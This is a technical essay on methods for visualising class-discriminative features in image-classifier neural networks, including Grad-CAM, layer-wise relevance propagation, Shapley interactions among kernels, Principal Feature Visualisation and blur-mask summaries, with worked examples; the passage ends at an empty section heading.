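# Group visualisation of class-discriminative features in neural networks

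## What a single-image explanation shows and what it leaves out

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "horse". Today's classifiers are neural networks. Training on labelled pictures sets millions of numbers inside the network, but these numbers don't make it clear why a particular picture was labelled a ship. The usual way to explain such a result is an attribution map, a heatmap over one picture that assigns each region a share of the result for one class. Group visualisation uses many pictures at once to show the features that recur in a class. Ideally, it also identifies which of these features distinguish the class from others and which ones the network relies on. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call an explanation of a single sample local, one of a group or class of pictures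 semi-local, and one of the entire model global.

Many group methods reuse components of single-image maps, and some combine the maps directly, so any errors in the maps carry over to the group result.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters, called kernels, across that grid. At each position, a kernel multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The sums then pass through a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each kernel produces a grid of responses called a channel, and each response is called an activation.

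Kernels in the next layer slide over all the channels of the layer before, so they respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a progression from edges through corners and rectangles to boxes and finally cars. This sequence is idealised, but later layers do respond to more complex patterns. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grid.

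VGG-16, a network used throughout this literature, takes 224 × 224-pixel images as input. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a 14 × 14 grid of activations, so each cell corresponds roughly to a 16 × 16-pixel square of the image, though it depends on a wider area. The remaining layers reduce these 100,352 activations to one score per class. The copy used in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) had 1,000 classes. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, the two attribution methods that matter most for what follows, both explain the class score before the softmax.

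### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start with the channels of the last convolutional layer and measure how much the class score would rise if a channel's activations rose slightly. This is a gradient. Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Averaging the gradient over the grid gives each channel one weight:

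$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

The map is then the weighted sum of the channels, with everything below zero removed:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

With two channels and made-up weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. A cell with activations of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to other objects in the image. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes spread beyond the target class and located it less well.

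Why should an averaged gradient be the right weight? The cleanest case is a network that averages each channel over the grid and feeds the averages straight into a linear classifier with weights $w_k^c$. There

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij},$$

and the derivative with respect to any one cell is $w_k^c/Z$. Up to a constant, Grad-CAM has recovered the classifier's own weight, and the map before the ReLU is a true breakdown of the score by position. Networks with more layers after the last convolution lose this exactness. The gradient there depends on the picture, the same channel can get different weights in different pictures, and the map rests on a linear approximation.

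Selvaraju and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing their Grad-CAM maps with a more laborious method, which covers patches of the picture one at a time and records the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this method was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to the pixels. Grad-CAM's agreement was therefore closer, but still far from perfect.

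### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM rests on how the score would change. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score that is already there. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same at each layer:

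$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_p R_p$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score, $R_j^{(l+1)}$ the relevance of unit $j$ in layer $l+1$, and $R_p$ the share of pixel $p$. A unit hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed when the network processed the picture. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, it receives

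$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j ,$$

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.

In a made-up network, the class score is 6, of which hidden unit H contributed 4 and hidden unit K contributed 2. H took three quarters of its input from pixel *a* and one quarter from pixel *b*. K took one quarter from *b* and three quarters from pixel *c*. Dividing each unit's contribution in the same proportions gives 3 to pixel *a*, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to pixel *b*, and 1.5 to pixel *c*, which add up to the class score of 6.

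In real networks, the pixel shares sum to the class score only approximately. Each unit has a constant term, the bias, that belongs to no pixel and absorbs part of the relevance. The small number that Bach and colleagues add to the denominator to keep it away from zero also absorbs some.

A more serious problem is that different maps can satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction. Nothing in a picture could then count against the label, which is absurd for most problems. Their proportional rule is better because it allows negative relevance, but LRP is still a family of rules, and whoever draws the map must choose one.

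### Two meanings of "class-discriminative"

Selvaraju and colleagues call a visual explanation class-discriminative if it locates the target category in the image. In their standard picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog, while Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map for both. They also multiplied the two kinds of map together to make a sharper one, Guided Grad-CAM. They then showed 43 crowd workers visualisations of pictures with exactly two labelled categories. The workers named the intended category 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing between two categories would give 50%, so the improvement is real, but the maps were not easy to read.

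When "class-discriminative" describes a single-image explanation, it means that the map of the image changes with the class being asked about. The term is also used for features across a collection of images, where it means that a feature's presence separates images of one class from images of others. The two meanings are easy to confuse. In a picture of a cat and a dog, a map that covers only the cat has located it, but the fur it highlights doesn't separate a tiger cat from a Persian. "Class-sensitive" is a better term for the maps, which leaves "class-discriminative" for the features.

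Class sensitivity is also weaker than the cat-and-dog picture suggests. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) drew two maps for each of a set of single-label images, one for the class the network ranked highest and one for the runner-up. They measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps. A method passed if a statistical test could rule out a median overlap of 50% or more, which is a lenient bar. They tested five methods, all Grad-CAM or its relatives, and most failed. I see no contradiction with the earlier result, since a cat and a dog occupy different parts of a picture, whereas two candidate labels for one object apply to the same pixels.

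Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, trace the problem to the classifier's weights. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a picture of a Blue Grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical, because the blue body raises both scores. The remedy is to explain the difference between two scores instead of one score alone. For a rival class $d$, the channel weight becomes

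$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison (0.6 by default). The blue body fades and the wings come forward. The measured gain is modest. On a dataset of 525 bird species, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and recorded how far confidence in the true class fell relative to its closest rival: 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with their version.

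LRP has the same weakness. Iwana and colleagues describe a toy network where one unit contributes equally to two classes. The unit can't help to choose between them, yet plain LRP gives it the most relevance. Their version of LRP subtracts the relevance of rival classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) divides explanations by the same distinction, into pointwise ones ("why this class?") and contrastive ones ("why this class and not that one?").

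To choose the rival classes, Williamson and colleagues find those that the network most often confuses with the target on a separate set of images. They then remove from the target's gradient whatever it has in common with the average gradient of those classes. So even this correction to a single-image map uses information from many images.

### Why averaging the maps does not help

If the map for one picture of a ship covers the sails, it does not show whether sails matter in any other picture, or whether the network recognises ships without sails in a quite different way. Even "sails" may be the wrong description. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, gives the example of a highlighted region that might stand for "bird beak" or just "bright area".

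Selvaraju and colleagues had to consider whether a pattern recurred across images when they examined a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine pictures of each. It reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with a different mix of people. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender, but most of the evidence came from the collection as a whole. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the class sizes fixed, accuracy rose to 90%.

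Averaging single-image maps, the obvious way to describe a whole class, can hide the features that the individual maps show. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrate this with ships. Their LRP maps of individual pictures mark the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, depending on the ship, while the average map marks the centre of the picture.

The arithmetic makes this unavoidable. For $n$ pictures the average at pixel $p$ is

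$$\bar R_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}R_p^{(m)},$$

which adds up whatever happens to lie at that coordinate: a sail in one picture, a wheelhouse in the next, open sky in another. Photographers tend to put the ship in the middle, and the average faithfully records their habit. A feature that always sits at the same coordinates, such as a tag in one corner, would survive, diluted by all the pictures without it.

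Averaging channel activations instead of pixels would remove the position problem, but it would still merge decision strategies, the distinct sets of evidence a network uses to recognise one class. If half the ship images strongly activate a sail channel and the other half a wheelhouse channel, the average is the same as if every image activated both at half strength. This would matter less for a linear classifier on fixed features, because each feature has the same weight for every example. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a non-linear classifier can rely on different features for different examples, so a single ranking of features describes none of the examples well.

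### Common, discriminative, used

In an invented example, a collection holds 100 pictures of one bird species and 100 pictures of other things. A researcher records which pictures contain water, an orange breast or a photographer's tag. For each of two networks, P and Q, the researcher then hides each feature in turn and measures the average drop in the bird's class score over the bird pictures that contain that feature.

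| Feature | Bird pictures with it | Other pictures with it | Score drop, network P | Score drop, network Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 90 | 80 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Orange breast | 60 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Photographer's tag | 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Water is the most common feature of the class, so a display of "what these pictures share" would put it first. But it barely discriminates, because only 90 of the 170 pictures with water (53%) show the bird, and a blind guess would be right half the time. The orange breast discriminates well, since 60 of the 62 pictures with it show the bird. The tag discriminates perfectly but appears in only a fifth of the class.

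None of this shows which features a network uses. The counts describe the pictures, so they are the same for P and Q, even though P relies heavily on the tag and Q does not use it. The tag is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the class in this collection but is not part of the bird, so P will do poorly on pictures from another photographer.

The size of an average effect also depends on which pictures are included, so a rare shortcut can dominate some decisions and still look minor in a summary of the class. In pictures with a tag, P loses 3.0 points when the tag is hidden, more than when the orange breast is hidden. Averaged over all 100 bird pictures, the loss is 0.6 points for the tag and 1.5 for the breast.

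Network Q's score drops by 1.2 points when water is hidden, even though water hardly separates the classes. Perhaps water raises the scores of several other classes by just as much, so hiding it lowers them all and the label doesn't change. Checking this would require recording the other classes' scores too. Covering a feature with a grey patch may also lower the score simply because the network wasn't trained on images with grey patches. If two features provide the same evidence, removing only one may barely change the score. Counterfactual images, which an editing program alters until the classifier changes its label, are a more elaborate test of the same kind.

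Lapuschkin and colleagues found something close to a real example of networks P and Q. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images, about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag that nobody had noticed. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both scored well on horses. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Counting tags could not have distinguished the two classifiers. In their survey, Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that find associations from methods that intervene on a model, and regard intervention as the more direct evidence of causal influence.

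### Clustering and matrix factorisation

In the bird table, the features to count were already known. In real work, group methods mostly have to find them, and they do much of this with two standard techniques. Another invented table, showing the activations of three channels on four bird pictures, illustrates both.

| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Cluster | Amount of pattern 1 | Amount of pattern 2 |
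|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | I | 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | I | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 6 | II | 0 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | I | 2 | 1 |

Clustering groups similar rows together. In the common version, *k*-means, the user picks the number of groups and the program places that many centre points. It assigns each row to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until nothing changes. With two groups, the best split puts A, B and D together and leaves C alone. The groups depend on what the rows contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, cluster relevance maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) objects that this sorts pictures by where the evidence lies rather than by what it means.

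Picture D is an awkward case. It has a fair amount of whatever channel 3 responds to, but a cluster is all or nothing, and D's resemblance to C disappears. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. It approximates the whole table by the product of two smaller ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&3&0\\4&2&0\\0&2&6\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\2&0\\0&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

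Each row of the last matrix is a pattern, a combination of channels that rise and fall together. The matrix before it gives the amount of each pattern in each picture. D contains two parts of pattern 1 and one part of pattern 2. If pattern 1 corresponded to the orange breast and pattern 2 to the tag, D would show both.

At this size the factorisation doesn't reduce the amount of data, but with 1,000 pictures, 512 channels and 10 patterns, it replaces 512,000 numbers with 15,120, and a person can inspect the 10 patterns one by one. The fit is then only approximate, and the user chooses the number of patterns, as with clusters. More than one answer is also possible, because doubling a pattern and halving its amounts gives the same product, and sometimes quite different patterns fit equally well.

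Both techniques find patterns that recur in the table they are given. If that table covers only the 100 bird pictures, water will very likely be one of the strongest patterns, and the result won't show that 80 of the other pictures also contain water.

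## Groups of convolutional kernels tied to a class

Unlike the patterns in the factorised bird table, the features in Shi, Li and Yamaguchi's *Group visualization of class-discriminative features* (2020) are tied to a class from the start. The paper defines class-discriminative feature groups as the features extracted by groups of convolutional kernels that correlate with a particular image class. One method detects these groups, and another highlights the image regions associated with a particular output and shows which groups come from which regions. The "group" in the title is a group of kernels, so the display can still concern a single image.

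The researchers apply the method to adversarial images, which are altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network mislabel them. The display shows the features "lost" in the altered image. They also apply the method to an image containing a non-class object, one outside the class in question, and present both cases as ways to debug a network's failures and successes.

Adversarial images suit this approach because they look the same as the originals, yet their activations must differ somewhere for the label to change. But the lost features may not be the cause of the error. The alteration might work mainly by adding evidence for the wrong class, with the right class's features weakening as a side effect. Restoring the lost activations and checking whether the right label returns would test this.

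*Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept* uses an attack to find the kernels that matter for a class. The method learns one occluding pattern for the entire class, which suppresses the class's critical kernels until the network changes its prediction. It then scores each kernel by how its activation changed.

### One kernel at a time

Earlier work tied individual kernels to classes. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used the kind of network for which Grad-CAM is exact, where every kernel has one weight per class. Ranking the kernels by their weights for a class gives its "class-specific units", which the paper illustrates with the image regions that activate them most. But it concluded that a combination of these units guides each classification, much as several words together reveal the topic of a text.

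*On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (2017) compares kernels' activations rather than their weights. A large weight doesn't show how often a kernel responds to the class. For each kernel and class, the paper measures the signed Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distribution of the kernel's activations over images of the class and the distribution over all other images. A value near zero means the distributions are almost identical. A kernel with a high value for "buffet" responded to food on plates, and one with a high value for "cloister" responded to Gothic arches. For a class of whales, a wheel-detecting kernel should score far below zero.

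This distance depends on which other classes are in the collection. If the collection held only whales and clownfish, the kernels that score lowest for whales would be those that score highest for clownfish, most likely detectors of orange patterns. The distance also does not measure whether the classifier uses the kernel.

In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) automatically identified the internal features relevant to a set of classes and showed them as average visualisations for the whole model. When the network labelled a new picture, they added visualisations derived from those features to the label.

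### Kernels that matter only together

Shi and colleagues list Shapley values and matrix decomposition among their keywords. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. With kernels as the players and a class score as the winnings, write $N$ for the set of $n$ kernels and $v(S)$ for the class score when only the kernels in $S$ are switched on. The Shapley value of kernel $k$ is

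$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big)$$

The last bracket is the gain from adding $k$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. If the kernels are switched on one at a time, the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the kernels in $S$ come before $k$. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from switching $k$ on, over all orders.

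The table gives invented class scores for one image in three networks, each with kernels A, B and C.

| Kernels switched on | A and B matter only together | A and B add up | A and B are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| B and C | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the network where A and B matter only together, A might respond to the colour orange and B to feathers. Fruit is orange too, and every bird has feathers, so only the combination counts towards the class. Kernel A adds 0 to the empty set, 6 to B, 0 to C and 6 to B and C together. The weights of these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

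$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac16\cdot 6+\tfrac16\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 6=3 .$$

B also gets 3 and C gets 2, so the three shares add up to the full score of 8. Cruder tests give misleading results. If only one kernel is on at a time, C looks like the only useful one. Turning off one kernel at a time lowers the score by 6, 6 and 2, and these losses add up to 14, more than the full score of 8.

But the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2 in all three networks. They divide the joint evidence fairly without revealing that it is joint. To see that, the pair has to be measured as a pair:

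$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This interaction is 6 in the network where A and B matter only together, 0 where their effects add, and −6 where either can replace the other. In the first network, the group provides evidence that neither channel provides alone.

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, 2024) applies interactions to pixels. *HINT* (Wang, 2022) uses Shapley-based scores to find several neurons that contribute to one concept and single neurons that contribute to many. As the table shows, high individual scores would not establish whether the contributing neurons depend on each other. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong) also studies how combinations of neurons encode concepts.

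Anyone using these measures on a real layer must sample or approximate, because a layer of 512 kernels has $2^{512}$ subsets and 130,816 pairs. They must also decide what "switched off" means. Setting a channel to zero has the same drawback as covering part of a picture with grey. *A hybrid hierarchical health monitoring solution for autonomous detection, localization and quantification*, a study of damage to wind turbine blades, instead defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. Different definitions can give different values for the same kernel.

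A Shapley value also describes only one image. *Interpretable EEG biomarkers for neurological disease models in mice using bag-of-waves classifiers* proposes a summary for a whole class, which works equally well for pictures. It averages a feature's Shapley values over the dataset, after reversing the sign for every example outside the class. A feature gets a high value only if it both separates the classes and affects the network's score. If the score of network Q from the earlier bird example were linear in its three features, with the score drops as coefficients, the summary would be 0.75 for the orange breast, 0.06 for water and 0.01 for the photographer's tag. For network P, the tag's value would be 0.30.

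### Factorising the activations

Factorisation avoids searching through subsets by looking for channels that are active together. However, two kernels may fire on the same patches without the classifier combining them, so channels that are active together do not necessarily affect the classification jointly.

*Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, by Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, is an early example. They factorised the last-layer activations of each image separately into non-negative components. These tended to form compact blobs, which a standard blob detector turned into patches. They passed each patch through VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, and averaged each channel at five depths of the network, which gave a list of 1,472 numbers per patch. They then clustered these lists across all the training images to match the parts that the factorisation had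 found in different images.

Each cluster was displayed as the five patches nearest its centre. For six ImageNet classes related to driving, the patches showed car wheels, bicycle wheels, legs, hats and construction cranes, though nobody had labelled any of these parts. For photographs of 196 kinds of car, they showed headlights, grilles and emblems.

Kolouri and colleagues tested whether the patterns held useful information by counting how many of each image's patches fell in each cluster. On the driving images, these counts alone gave 81.9% accuracy, against 85.18% for VGG-19. Combining the counts with VGG-19 raised accuracy to 91.49%, cutting the network's error by 42.5%. On the cars, the combination raised accuracy from 62.47% to 73.21%. The gain was much smaller with ResNet-152, a stronger network, whose accuracy on the driving images rose from 92.02% to 92.85%.

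These results show that the patterns carry information about the class. If anything, they also suggest that VGG-19's classifier did not make full use of the patterns, since adding them would otherwise have gained little.

### Principal Feature Visualisation

Bakken, Kvam and colleagues, in *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), factorise a whole batch of images at once. The procedure needs no class labels and only one pass through the network:

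1. Run the batch through the network and keep the activations of its layers.
2. Arrange the last convolutional layer as a table, with a row for every grid cell of every image and a column for every channel. Six images in VGG-16 give 6 × 14 × 14 = 1,176 rows and 512 columns.
3. Subtract the averages, so that the table records departures from what is typical of the batch.
4. Factorise the table by singular value decomposition, which finds uncorrelated patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for. Keep the three strongest, known as principal components.
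5. Use each cell's amounts of the three components as its red, green and blue values. Enlarge the coloured grid to the size of the image, brighten it where the earlier layers were most active, and rescale the result.

If $X$ is the table and $\bar X$ the averages, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$X-\bar X=USV^{\top},\qquad D=\text{the first three columns of }US .$$

Because one factorisation covers all the cells, red stands for the same combination of channels in every image of a batch, but for a different combination in another batch. In a batch of six pictures of dogs and cats, the method gave different colours to dogs, cats and background, while in a batch of one picture it gave different colours to features such as ears and nose. *TorchPRISM* (Szandała, 2021) offers a similar tool that also keeps colours consistent across a batch.

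Comparing images within a batch can help explain mistakes. VGG-16 misclassified a springer spaniel in water as a goose, so Bakken and colleagues put the picture in a batch with three correctly classified spaniels and three geese. The dog's head had the same red as the other spaniels, but its body lacked that red and had the strong green of the geese. They attributed the mistake to the water hiding parts of the body. This is plausible, but the colours alone can't establish it. Covering the same parts of a spaniel on dry land would test it directly.

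They also used the colours to predict how VGG-16 would perform on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2012 after retraining only its final layer. Cows, horses and sheep had similar colours, so they expected the network to confuse these classes, but to rarely confuse cats and dogs. The retrained network did confuse cows with both horses and sheep. However, it confused horses and sheep at rates of only 1.5% and 2.3%, while the rate for dogs and cats reached 5.5%. Chairs and sofas had weak colours and poor results, as predicted, but potted plants also had weak colours and reached 82%, the same as horses.

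### Variation and the decision

When Bakken and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the maps changed completely. The method therefore depends on what the network has learned, unlike some attribution methods.

However, the test doesn't connect the maps to the label. Principal Feature Visualisation doesn't use the layers after the last convolution, so two networks with the same convolutional layers and different final layers would produce identical maps for a batch, even if they classified every image differently. The retraining experiment is an example, since it changed the classifier but not the convolutional layers.

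A channel can vary greatly without affecting the class score. For example, suppose that a water channel has an activation of 0 in half the cells of a batch and 20 in the other half, which gives a variance of 100. A beak channel is 0 or 2 equally often, which gives a variance of 1, and the two channels vary independently. The first principal component is then the water channel, with 99% of the variance. If the class score is five times the beak activation, the dominant colour marks the water channel, which has no effect on the score.

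Bakken and colleagues write in their paper that the method "focuses on feature variance instead of evidence for a decision". *Principal feature visualization*, a project page from SINTEF, the institute where they developed the method, describes it as highlighting the most "important" pixels for the network's decision, but the algorithm supports only the paper's description.

One class can also raise a component's value while another lowers it. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) draws a heatmap for each principal component. A cat's face appeared to raise the first component and a dog's face to lower it, so the component distinguished the two animals but was not a feature of either.

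*Decom-CAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the decomposition depend on the class by first multiplying each activation by the gradient of the class score. In the invented batch, the water channel would become zero everywhere and the beak would dominate. But *Decom-CAM* decomposes one image at a time, so the images in a batch no longer share colours, and the result relies on the linear approximation behind any gradient.

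### Training the groups in

All these methods leave the network unchanged. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network so that each class has its own cluster of kernels, which the paper calls filters. The aim is to reduce entanglement, in which one filter serves many classes and one class uses many filters.

The method learns a table of probabilities with a row for each class and a column for each filter. For an image of class $y$, it includes filter $i$ in the cluster with probability $p_{y,i}$ and sets the channels of all the other filters to zero. The same classifier then labels the image twice, once from all the channels and once from the cluster alone. Training minimises

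$$L=L_{\text{all}}+\lambda L_{\text{cluster}},$$

where the two terms are the classification errors and $\lambda$ is 2 by default. Random inclusion has no gradient, so Guo and colleagues rewrite each yes-or-no draw as its probability plus a constant, which lets training adjust the probabilities.

If the cluster were chosen by the true label, the classifier could recognise the class from which channels were still on. In their experiment, the cluster error fell to zero almost at once. They therefore choose the cluster by a label drawn from the network's first prediction. This prevents the problem early in training, when the predictions are poor. Later, the choice still passes the network's first guess to the classifier, so high accuracy from the cluster may partly repeat that guess.

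The table gives their test accuracies for ResNet-18, with and without the added training.

| Dataset | Training | All filters | Cluster only | All except the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Standard | 95.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| | PICNN | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Standard | 75.5% | 3.9% | 75.3% |
| | PICNN | 72.4% | 70.7% | 13.1% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Standard | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
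| | PICNN | 55.5% | 51.4% | 8.2% |

Removing a cluster from the specially trained network badly damages its performance, so the network depends on that cluster. The comparison with standard training is less informative, because Guo and colleagues assigned the standard network's filters to clusters at random. The poor accuracy of these random clusters doesn't show how well carefully detected groups, such as those of Shi and colleagues, would have done. The mutual information between a filter's activation and the class, which can be measured without removing filters, rose from 0.191 to 0.243 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.020 to 0.026 on CIFAR-100.

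The separation is also incomplete in some networks. On six animal classes, EfficientNet-B0 still reached 87.3% accuracy without the relevant cluster. With DenseNet-121, accuracy without the cluster was higher after the special training, which was meant to lower it.

Even a perfectly separated cluster would show only which filters are tied to a class, not what they detect. A filter that detects the photographer's tag would still fit in the bird's cluster. Guo and colleagues checked some clusters with Grad-CAM. The maps for an animal's own cluster sometimes covered more of its body than the maps for all filters did, while the maps for the remaining clusters mostly highlighted things like meadow and road.

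Guo and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the network's ability to tell classes apart. This holds for their datasets of six or ten classes, where accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +3.7 points across ten architectures. But accuracy fell by 3.1 points with 100 classes and by 6.4 with 200. One likely reason is that many classes normally share filters. A fur detector, for example, helps to recognise dozens of animals, and a network that must keep a separate one for each animal has fewer filters left for other features.

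## Clusters of salient image parts

Someone still has to work out what the kernels in a cluster detect. Another approach finds the parts of each image that the network needs to recognise the class, then groups the parts that look alike. Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries* and call each group a visual summary. For the network AlexNet, the summaries of the class "robin" show heads, bodies, and legs with the lower body. One image can contribute to several summaries because the method clusters parts rather than whole relevance maps.

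### Blurring the evidence away

To find the parts in one picture, the method looks for a small region which, once blurred, stops the network from recognising the class. The idea comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A mask $m$ gives each pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays sharp, a pixel with the value 0 gets the full blur, and values in between give a weaker blur. Write $\Phi(x;m)$ for the picture $x$ after blurring and $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$, which here means the output of the softmax rather than the class score. Godi and colleagues minimise

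$$f_c(\Phi(x;m))+\lambda_1\sum_u(1-m_u)+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m_u\|_3^3+\lambda_3\sum_u m_u(1-m_u).$$

The first term falls as the network becomes less confident in the class. The second increases with every blurred pixel; without it, the best mask would blur the whole picture. The third penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, $\nabla m_u$, which discourages specks and ragged outlines. Godi and colleagues added the last term, which is zero when a mask value is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes the mask to either blur a pixel fully or leave it unchanged.

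The paper describes high mask values as marking the salient pixels, but under that reading the size term would reward blurring everything. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) makes the blur proportional to $1-m_u$, which is the convention used here.

The search takes 450 steps. The first 300 use $\lambda_1=0.01$, $\lambda_2=0.0001$ and $\lambda_3=0$, which gives an approximate, soft mask. For the remaining 150, $\lambda_2$ rises to 1 and $\lambda_3$ to 2. Along a row of pixels, a mask that falls from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring pixels has a roughness of 1, while one that falls in four equal steps has a roughness of only $4\times(1/4)^3=1/16$, so the roughness term alone favours soft edges. The last term adds $2\times0.625=1.25$ for the three in-between pixels. Together, the two terms now give the soft edge a penalty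 of 1.31, compared with 1 for the sharp edge.

Fong and colleagues object that the terms, such as the amount of blur and the loss of probability, have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and nobody can say which is right. For example, the size term as written adds 1 for every 100 fully blurred pixels, which is as much as the probability could ever fall. If the program averages over the pixels instead of adding them up, blurring the entire picture adds only 0.01. They instead fix the area of the mask in advance and look for the most effective mask of that area. This would suit group visualisation, because masks of equal area are easier to compare across pictures.

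A second danger is that the search finds a mask that fools the network without locating the evidence. Fong and Vedaldi show one such mask that put elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting a pole. They made such masks harder to find by smoothing the mask and shifting the picture randomly by a few pixels at each step. Godi and colleagues' objective has no random shifts, and the sharp edges it produces might themselves disturb a network trained on ordinary photographs.

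Godi and colleagues tested the masks on 18 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Blurring lowered the probability of the right class by 99.96% on average with their sharp masks and by 99.74% with the smooth masks of Fong and Vedaldi. Cutting the smooth masks off at a threshold, so that they covered the same area as the sharp ones, reduced the drop to 97.70%. The original smooth masks left little room for improvement, and the search optimises this same drop. The comparison at equal area is more useful, and it suggests that optimising a sharp mask works better than sharpening a smooth one afterwards.

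The 99.96% drop is also for the mask as a whole. If a mask covers a robin's head and legs, the drop doesn't show how much the legs contributed. Blurring only the legs would help measure this, but it could understate their contribution because parts can substitute for each other, just as kernels can.

### From masks to summaries

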